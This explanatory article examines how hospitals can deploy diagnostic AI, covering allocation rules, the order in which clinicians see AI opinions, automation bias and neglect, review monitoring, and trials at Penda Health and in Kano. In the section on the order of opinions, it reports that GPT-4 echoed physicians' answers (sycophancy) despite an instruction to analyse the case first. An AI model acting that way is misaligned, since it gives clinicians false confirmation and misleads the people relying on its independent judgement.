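A threshold that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular group. If the AI gives older women's cancers lower scores than younger women's, the same threshold will miss more cancers in older women, and this may not show in the overall figures because the two groups' errors cancel out. The hospital needs to check calibration separately for each large group of patients, which again takes more cases.

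The rule can also change the clinicians' work in ways that the original data did not reflect. Once the AI has taken the easy cases, the remaining ones are more likely to show disease and more likely to be ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this may change how difficult radiologists expect their cases to be. Radiologists might become more careful or more inclined to see disease, and a whole day of difficult images is more tiring than a mixed one. A hospital should therefore measure their accuracy again after it introduces the rule.

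Finally, a rule for assigning cases usually compares the AI with an average clinician, but the patient is seen by whoever is on duty. CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists in the experiment but less accurate than the best fifth or so. Sending a borderline X-ray to one of the best radiologists could improve on the AI's decision, but a weaker radiologist could make it worse.

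## Showing the AI's opinion without displacing the clinician's judgement

Under any allocation rule, some cases will go to both the clinician and the AI. For those cases, the hospital has to decide when and how the clinician sees the AI's opinion. A good arrangement helps her accept the AI's correct answers without giving up her own correct ones.

### Six arrangements

Suppose a man has too much calcium in his blood after weeks in bed with a broken leg. Long immobility can cause this, because bones that bear no weight release calcium, but so can cancer. An AI system has read his results and put cancer at the top of its list. His doctor could learn this in several ways:

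| Arrangement | What happens | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The doctor sees the AI's list before forming her own view | It may include diseases she would not have considered | She anchors on cancer, and reads everything else in that light |
| Clinician first | She records her diagnosis, then sees the list | The hospital can see what the AI changed | It takes longer, and she may defend her first answer |
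| Both at once | The AI's opinion appears beside the record, or during the consultation | She can use it while she is still gathering facts | It may distract her from the patient |
| On request | She consults the AI only if she wants to | It takes no time in easy cases | A doctor who is confident and wrong has no reason to ask |
| Background check | The software alerts her only when it finds a possible mistake | It seldom interrupts | She ignores alerts if too many are false |
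| Draft for approval | The AI writes the plan, and nothing happens until she approves it | It saves the most work | She approves plans without checking them |

Xu and colleagues found that in most research on AI-assisted clinical decisions, clinicians see the AI's opinion first, make their own judgement before seeing it, or see it only on request. Other arrangements have had some testing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* evaluated a voice system that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient, and clinics in Kenya have tried background alerts with real patients.

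### A plan that waits for a physician's approval

Google has tested the draft-for-approval arrangement with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of the system that took histories at the Boston clinic. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), g-AMIE interviews patients by text chat but must not give them any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to their case. A separate AI agent checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it.

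g-AMIE starts with a general history. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that would help to tell them apart, then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. Afterwards it writes a note covering what the patient reported, any measurable findings, its assessment and its plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later sees the transcript, note and message on one screen. She can edit the note and the message, and she either approves the message or contacts the patient herself. In Boston a physician had to watch every chat live, whereas this physician can review cases whenever she has time.

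The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients to compare g-AMIE with early-career physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All three were barred from giving advice while they took histories, and all wrote the same kind of note. Experienced physicians then reviewed their work. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE above both groups on most measures, including the quality of the history, diagnoses and plans. Decisions after review were also better for g-AMIE's cases. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took less time than physicians had spent on a full consultation in earlier research.

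The comparison favours g-AMIE, because clinicians rarely have to take a history without giving any advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. A better draft leads to a better final decision even if the reviewer changes nothing, so better decisions don't show that the reviewers caught many errors.

One of g-AMIE's real notes, which the paper reproduces, failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. An omission like this is harder for a reviewer to notice than a false statement, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the screen.

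### The order of opinions

In the earlier trial on diagnosis, access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same six vignettes and scoring in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* to test whether a more structured system would help physicians more. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they recruited 70 American physicians, 39 residents and 31 attendings, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six cases.

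The researchers did not retrain GPT-4, but gave it a long set of instructions that made each case follow fixed steps:

1. The physician pastes in the whole case.
2. The AI lists five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps.
3. The AI produces a synthesis, a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short criticism of each.
4. The physician can question the AI, then submits final answers.

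The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and could ask for the synthesis afterwards. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians worked out their answers using ordinary references, pasted those answers in with the case, and read the AI's analysis and the synthesis. They then had to revise or confirm their answers.

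| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The published paper also gives a median of 89.5% for the AI alone, which is probably the source of the 90% in its abstract. The other scores are means, so they should be compared with the AI's mean of 87%.

Physicians in the clinician-first group scored 6.8 points higher than those using ordinary references (confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6), and those in the AI-first group scored 9.9 points higher (4.7 to 15). Neither group outscored the AI alone, so the trial found no complementarity. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points and could easily have missed one of 3.

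No separate group worked without AI. The 75% is the score for the clinician-first group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from reviewing each case twice. Reviewing cases twice can't explain the AI-first group's higher score, because those physicians submitted only one set of answers.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the system's design, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. They are probably right that the model was not the reason, but it is unclear which part of the design helped. Physicians in the earlier trial wrote their own prompts, whereas in this one everyone pasted in the full case and received a full analysis. That alone might explain most of the gain, especially since the AI-first group did at least as well even though the synthesis was optional for them. The physicians were also more used to generative AI; only 8%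 had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these than the clinician-first group (1.1 to 16). Because these decisions affect the patient most directly, the result is a reason to seriously consider showing the AI's opinion first. But it was a secondary result in an exploratory trial, and the interval includes differences too small to matter.

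Because the clinician-first group recorded answers before seeing the AI's, the researchers could compare their scores before and after. Scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of the 12 fell by a single point on a four-point scale, but the scores don't measure whether a worse answer would have injured a patient. Seeing the AI's answer first may also have made some physicians' answers worse, but the researchers couldn't check this because those physicians hadn't recorded earlier answers.

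Another weakness of the clinician-first order was that the AI tended to echo the physician. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering her answers, but did not reliably do so. The researchers examined 29 cases from each group. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses that physicians had given for the same vignette in only 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

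LLMs often agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. A physician who gives her answers first may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her. An instruction in the prompt did not prevent this repetition, so the software should store the AI's completed analysis before showing the AI the physician's answers.

Cases also took longer on average when the clinician went first (688 seconds) than when the AI did (631 seconds). The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

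### Serial and concurrent work

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared serial work, in which the clinician assesses the case before seeing the AI's output, with concurrent work, in which she sees both together. The study tested PULSE, an AI that combines an LLM with a search of the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases in endocrinology (hormone disorders). PULSE's first choice of diagnosis was right in 57% of them. Without AI, a senior specialist was right in 66%, junior specialists in 35% and residents in 23%.

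Five junior specialists worked serially, diagnosing each case alone and then again after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently.

| | Serial, five specialists | Concurrent, three specialists | Concurrent, three residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 48–56% | 45–60% | 49–62% |
| Correlation with PULSE | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 | 0.39–0.75 |

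A correlation of 1 would mean that the physician and PULSE were right and wrong on exactly the same cases. The serial group ended up much closer to PULSE than the concurrent group did, even though its doctors committed to a diagnosis before reading PULSE's output. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after reading it, but none of them did better than PULSE alone. In the concurrent group, the best specialist beat PULSE by two cases and the best resident beat it by four.

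The serial group may have been right to follow the AI, since they had got most cases wrong on their own and it was more accurate. The study also included only 11 assisted physicians, with different people in each group, so personal habits could explain the difference. Even so, the result suggests that a clinician who writes down her own view may not keep it.

PULSE tended to err toward rare or malignant diseases, a pattern that a reviewer could learn. It could mistake high calcium caused by immobility for a sign of cancer, as in the example of the man with the broken leg. His doctor is more likely to correct that error if she knows the software makes it.

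### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias can affect even physicians who know about AI's faults. Qazi and his team measured it in a trial described in the protocol *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI and let them choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received some that were deliberately wrong. The second group scored 14 points lower.

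Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a mistaken laboratory report or a mistaken opinion from a colleague will also make more errors, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that doctors trust a machine too much, a trial would have to compare the effect of its wrong advice with that of the same advice from another source.

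Some of the 14-point difference may also come from the benefit of correct advice to the comparison group, rather than from harm caused by flawed advice. Suppose physicians score 75% alone and 85% with correct advice. If those given flawed advice recognise the errors and ignore it, they still score 75%, so the groups differ by 10 points even though nobody was misled.

Other studies give better evidence that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which incorrect AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the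 radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

These radiologists would very likely have rated more than 20% of the mammograms correctly on their own, so the suggestions probably drew many of them away from the right answer. But neither study seems to have tested the same advice from a human colleague, so the objection about the cause remains unanswered.

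The reason clinicians accept wrong AI advice matters to a hospital choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI should help most if clinicians defer to machines in particular, but if they are vulnerable to wrong information from any source, they need an easier way to check it. The education review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which supports making checks easier in either case. g-AMIE's screen does this by showing the transcript next to the note.

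### When clinicians reject the AI's findings

The experiment with 227 radiologists found the opposite failure, automation neglect, in which they gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In everyday work, neglect is hard to tell from good judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans came from eight sites in one American hospital system, which introduced AI between 2019 and 2022.

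When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Almost every alert reached the typical radiologist after she had opened the scan, so the software served mainly as a check running in the background.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the AI's first year of use and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell why the rejection rate fell. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the positive results were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. They may also have feared blame for missing a clot that the AI had found.

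The rejection rate alone can't show whether radiologists are making better decisions. If 88 of 100 patients flagged by the AI have a clot, radiologists who reject 30 alerts miss at least 18 clots, and the fall to 12 rejections is an improvement. If only 70 have a clot, rejecting 30 alerts could be exactly right, and radiologists who reject only 12 would diagnose clots in at least 18 people who don't have one. Those people might receive blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

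The study's other results don't show which of these explanations is correct. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on about 10% of scans both before and after the AI was introduced, and death rates hardly changed. A large benefit or harm is therefore less likely, but a modest change in missed clots would be hard to detect from these figures. To find out, a hospital has to compare the AI's alerts with confirmed diagnoses.

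### Remedies and their results

A remedy for automation bias can easily cause automation neglect, because the simplest way to make clinicians reject more wrong advice is to make them suspicious of all advice. Suppose a warning raises the share of the AI's errors that clinicians correct by 20 points, but also raises the share of its correct answers that they wrongly change by 3 points. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, the warning prevents 10 errors in every 100 cases and causes 1.5. If a tenth are wrong, it prevents 2 and causes 2.7. A warning that reduces errors in a trial where the AI is often wrong can therefore increase them in a clinic where the AI is usually right.

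**Nudges.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tested a combination of two nudges. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the six. One nudge was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three LLMs from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who saw both nudges scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (1.4 to 13.9).

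That is a useful gain, but the trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the rating. The rating also gave physicians three other models' assessment of the advice, so it did more than prompt them to think. It should work well on errors that other models can detect, which may have included the planted ones, but it would give a green light to a mistake that all the models share. Before adopting it, a hospital should test it on errors the AI makes in normal use, at the rate they normally occur.

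The traffic light is also the best evidence here for showing clinicians how much to trust each answer, though it was based on other models rather than ChatGPT's own confidence. Just showing the AI's probability is less promising, since it did not make the 227 radiologists more accurate on average. Everett and colleagues would like future systems to share well-calibrated confidence, but clinicians would also need to know how to combine it with their own confidence.

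Clinicians may catch more errors if they can see the AI's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

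Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with this format and 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone. Showing the reasoning still came out ahead in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. This test also removed the cases where the format could have made the most difference, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

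When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for the other formats. This is surprising, because doctors often list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Radiologists were about as likely to follow the advice whether or not the explanation was correct, which suggests that many did not check the explanation closely. The education review likewise reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

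A hospital can ask clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Neither Everett's trial nor Huang's comparison suggests that this makes the final answer more accurate, but it keeps clinicians practising unaided diagnosis, which may limit deskilling. It also gives the hospital the record it needs to tell whether the AI corrects clinicians' mistakes or causes them. To avoid slowing down every decision, the hospital could require a first answer in only a random sample of cases.

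**Planted test errors.** A hospital can also plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many its reviewers catch. Qazi and Dratsch used planted errors to measure how well people review, but they did not test whether regular planting keeps people alert. The measurement is sound if enough errors are planted. A team that catches 40 of 50 has a true detection rate between about 67% and 89%. The hospital should use copies of past cases, or make sure the software withdraws each error before anyone can act on it. It should also count how many correct answers the reviewers reject, in case the tests only make them more suspicious.

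### Signs that review has become nominal

Most hospital software already records who approved what, when, and with which changes. Several patterns in those records suggest that clinicians are approving the AI's output without judging it:

1. **Reviewers change fewer answers than the AI gets wrong.** If confirmed diagnoses show that the AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers change only 1% of its answers, they are missing at least four-fifths of its errors.
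2. **Rejections fall although the AI has not improved.** In the lung-scan study, the median radiologist's yearly rejection rate for positive results went from around 20% to zero. This could be justified trust, but it should prompt a check against confirmed diagnoses.
3. **Difficult cases take no longer than easy ones.** In Huang's study, the senior specialist spent more time on harder cases, while residents showed no clear pattern. The hospital needs to record how long the case was open on the screen. The lung-scan study's average of 3.6 hours from order to diagnosis includes waiting, so it can't show how carefully anyone read the scan.
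4. **Reviewers agree without opening the evidence.** For g-AMIE, this would mean approving the message without looking at the transcript. Seldom looking at the AI's evidence is not enough on its own. Radiologists who viewed the highlighted image for 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's positive results, the same as those who viewed it for 45%, and may simply have relied on their own reading of the scan. Someone who hardly ever looks and almost always agrees is more worrying.
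5. **Edits affect only the wording.** A reviewer who corrects spelling but never changes a diagnosis, a dose or a follow-up date is proofreading.
6. **Reviewers with similar cases behave very differently.** Five years after the AI arrived, some radiologists in the lung-scan study still rejected half of its positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. If their patients were alike, they can't all have been judging well.
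7. **Rejections drop when staff are busy or tired.** The lung-scan radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive results on day shifts and 15.4% at night, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger gap would suggest that the quality of review depends on the time of day.

Any of these patterns can have an innocent explanation. To check, the hospital can ask another clinician to judge a random sample of approved cases without seeing the AI's opinion or the first reviewer's decision. If the two clinicians disagree, a panel can use the patient's later course to decide who was right. The sample should include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the AI, because an AI error that the reviewer accepted looks the same in the records as a correct answer.

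## Testing the arrangement with real patients

Records of approvals and edits can show whether clinicians are reviewing the AI's work, but not whether patients are better off. To find that out, a hospital has to use the arrangement in its clinics and compare patients' outcomes with those under usual care.

Using AI with real patients involves difficulties that vignettes leave out. The record may lack a fact the AI needs because nobody asked the patient or wrote down the answer. Clinicians are also short of time. Vyonne Njeri, who works at a clinic in Nairobi, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour. A busy clinician may ignore good advice, and a patient with the right plan may still not recover.

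### From silent running to routine use

A hospital can limit the risk by working in stages:

1. **Silent running.** The software runs unseen, as in the British chest X-ray study. The hospital learns how often the software would raise an alarm and how often it would be right, but not how clinicians would respond.
2. **A small supervised pilot.** A few clinicians use the software while someone checks the cases and can step in. This can expose obvious dangers and practical faults, but it involves too few patients to measure outcomes.
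3. **A randomised trial.** Chance decides which clinicians or patients get the AI, so a difference in outcomes is more likely to come from the AI than from differences between the groups.
4. **Continued monitoring.** The hospital keeps checking after the trial, because staff, patients and software all change.

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, went through all these stages with a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of Penda's care. In the first version, from 2024, they had to click a button to get feedback from an LLM. Penda audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

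In the second version, GPT-4o checks the record whenever the officer finishes a section of it. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow mark means there is advice she can open. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, though she can leave her plan unchanged. Early use exposed faults that written cases would not have revealed. Some alerts arrived after the officer had already explained the plan to the patient, and the software slowed down when many officers used it at once.

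### Fewer errors in 2025

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the rest, the software ran in the background without showing them its output. Outside physicians then rated a sample of the visit notes without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

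After a one-month induction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They avoided one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%.

However, the physicians were rating notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. Fuller notes may explain part of the gain, as in the GPT-4 management trial. The raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error.

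The improvement can't all be credited to the software either. After the induction, Penda coached the clinicians who had AI Consult and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Before this coaching, their treatment errors were only 4% lower than the other group's, a difference that could be due to chance. It would be fairer to coach both groups. HealthDay's *Clinical decision support system does not improve CKD outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of software for chronic kidney disease in which kidney specialists trained the staff in both groups. Across 3,390 patients, the software improved neither physicians' behaviour nor patients' outcomes.

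Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Another reason to want an independent trial is that OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Treatment failure in the randomised trial

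*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. The team randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because an officer who learned something from the AI would still know it when treating her next patient.

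The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

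The raw percentages slightly favour care without AI, while the adjusted result favours care with it. The likeliest reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. A made-up example shows how such an imbalance can reverse a comparison:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
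|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate at each clinic is a quarter lower with AI. The overall rate is higher with AI because most of the AI patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion. Adjusting for the officer also prevents one officer with many patients and many failures from dominating the result.

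The adjusted figure is therefore the better comparison, but it is still uncertain. Michigan Public describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which could mislead a reader who doesn't know that the AI group had more failures in the raw count. Citing 2.2% against 2.0% as evidence of harm would be just as wrong. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but they are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

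The trial may also have understated the AI's effect. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult already. Anything they had learned from it would have reduced the difference between the two groups.

### Where the benefit was lost

A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (about 92%), and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%).

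Bad advice therefore can't explain most of the missing benefit, and neither can outright refusal. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, that leaves 484 of the 716 cases in which officers followed the advice at least in part. An officer might order the test the AI suggested but still prescribe the antibiotic it advised against. This looks like automation neglect, but a hospital that counted only accepted and rejected alerts would miss much of it.

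The panel may have been too harsh, because it worked from records while the officers had met the patients. The review also did not cover problems the AI failed to flag. To find those, a hospital would have to review visits with green marks as well.

Better notes may also have led to little improvement in treatment. The panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better, but other measures of care barely changed. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group received correct antibiotic treatment, compared with 46% in the other group. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with AI and 5.5% of those they assessed without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and few patients had a fever, but these results provide no evidence that treatment improved as much as the notes did.

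Better treatment also makes little difference to a patient who would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses clear up by themselves.

### Choosing an outcome and a sample size

The outcomes that matter most to patients are often the hardest to study. Deaths are rare in primary care. Ratings of notes are plentiful, but they may mostly measure how well the notes are written. Asking patients whether they sought care elsewhere can also mislead, because giving them drugs they don't need may make them less likely to leave. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

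Studies of missed disease also need long follow-up, such as the two years that MASAI allowed for cancers to appear. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would normally have sent home. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had missed it, the boy might have seemed well two weeks later, and his case would not have counted as a failure in the trial.

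For an outcome that either happens or does not, this formula gives the approximate number of patients a trial needs:

patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. The 7.85 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

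7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per arm

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer give less information than 90 patients of different officers. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. The same multiplier here gives about 16,200 patients per arm, more than three times as many as they analysed. They had planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which needs only about 2,300 per arm before the multiplier. Halving treatment failures would be remarkable, so the trial was always likely to miss a smaller, more plausible benefit.

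Detecting an effect on death and hospitalisation would need a far larger trial. To detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, which is close to the rates in the two groups, a trial would need about 55,000 patients per arm before allowing for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that finding modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The sample size also depends on how often clinicians act on the advice. Suppose 20 in 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and the AI's warnings could prevent 6 of these failures. If clinicians act on every warning, the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.4%, and a trial needs about 7,300 patients per arm. If they act on half, the rate falls only to 1.7%, and the trial needs about 31,700 per arm. It is therefore much cheaper to fix the causes of ignored warnings during the pilot than to enroll enough patients to compensate for them.

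Studying higher-risk patients also reduces the number needed. If 10% of patients normally have a treatment failure, a trial needs only about 2,000 per arm to detect a fall to 7.5%, the same relative reduction as from 2.0% to 1.5%. But the result would apply mainly to higher-risk patients.

A crossover design can also reduce the imbalance that complicated Penda's results. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, a trial with emergency patients, used this design. Each department worked with the software in some periods and without it in others, so researchers could compare each department with itself. The design suits an LLM less well if clinicians carry what they learned from it into the periods without it.

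### Physicians who examined the same patients

In the Nigerian study described earlier, Abaluck and colleagues compared health workers' plans before and after LLM feedback for 660 patients in the city of Kano. On-site physicians treated every patient, so the AI never affected anyone's care and the study can't show whether its feedback would have helped patients recover faster.

Testing with real patients can show how much the results depend on who judges the plans. Academic physicians and on-site physicians both rated the plans for 59 patients, the academics by reading the notes. The academics found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the assisted ones. The on-site physicians found errors in 93% of the unassisted plans and saw no significant improvement in the assisted ones. The patients were not typical, because the researchers had picked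 cases with serious errors or large changes, but both groups judged the same plans.

Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which the AI often prompted health workers to treat. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term danger, but the on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient would not keep taking the drugs.

The LLM made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it further away, so they hardly filtered the advice. These figures are approximate, because GPT-5 classified the suggestions and the physician's plan was not always right.

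Missing information explains only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's own description of each patient, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

One mistake would have been hard to foresee from written cases. A health worker received advice from the LLM to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient turned out to have malaria, but the same change could have led another patient to take the drug without needing it.

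The health workers themselves reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and made an error in 0.5%. A hospital that judged the pilot by staff satisfaction would have considered it a great success.

The Kenyan and Nigerian results suggest different remedies. At Penda, persuading officers to act on more red alerts looks worthwhile, because physicians approved of most of the advice. In Kano, the advice needs to improve first, because following every suggestion would have made two changes away from the physician's plan for every three towards it. The two results rest on different standards, though, and advice can be safe and appropriate without matching what a particular physician would do. A hospital should have someone examine a sample of its own patients to judge the AI's advice before pressing staff to follow it more often.

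### A certified product

Software that regulators have cleared may still need testing with real patients. Prof. Valmed, an LLM product for diagnosis, received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in which Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues tested the product with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The physicians diagnosed three written cases of rare diseases, not real patients, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

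In Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians who used Prof. Valmed raised their share of correct first choices from 22.2% to 33.3%. Physicians who used their ordinary references improved just as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%. Without this comparison group, the gain with Prof. Valmed would have looked like a substantial benefit.

Physicians worked faster with the software, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 seconds with ordinary references. They were also overconfident, as their confidence averaged 57% but only 33% of their first choices were right. A hospital could reasonably buy the product to save time, but it should first check whether confident doctors order fewer of the tests that would reveal their mistakes, since certification doesn't establish this.

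### What to monitor, and when to stop

After launch, a hospital should monitor each step between the software and the patient:

1. **Whether the alerts reach clinicians.** Early in Penda's 2025 rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts. At the time, the alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.
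2. **Whether clinicians act on them.** Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. With coaching and technical fixes, it fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while the silent software showed about 40% for clinicians without access. Because a clinician may be able to clear an alert by editing the note, the hospital should also check what she prescribed.
3. **Whether the advice is sound.** Physicians should regularly review a random sample, including visits where the software raised no concern.
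4. **What happens to patients.** Staff should investigate each serious event to find out whether the AI caused it, failed to prevent it or gave a warning that nobody heeded. Penda's review of 12 safety reports found no case in which the advice had caused harm.
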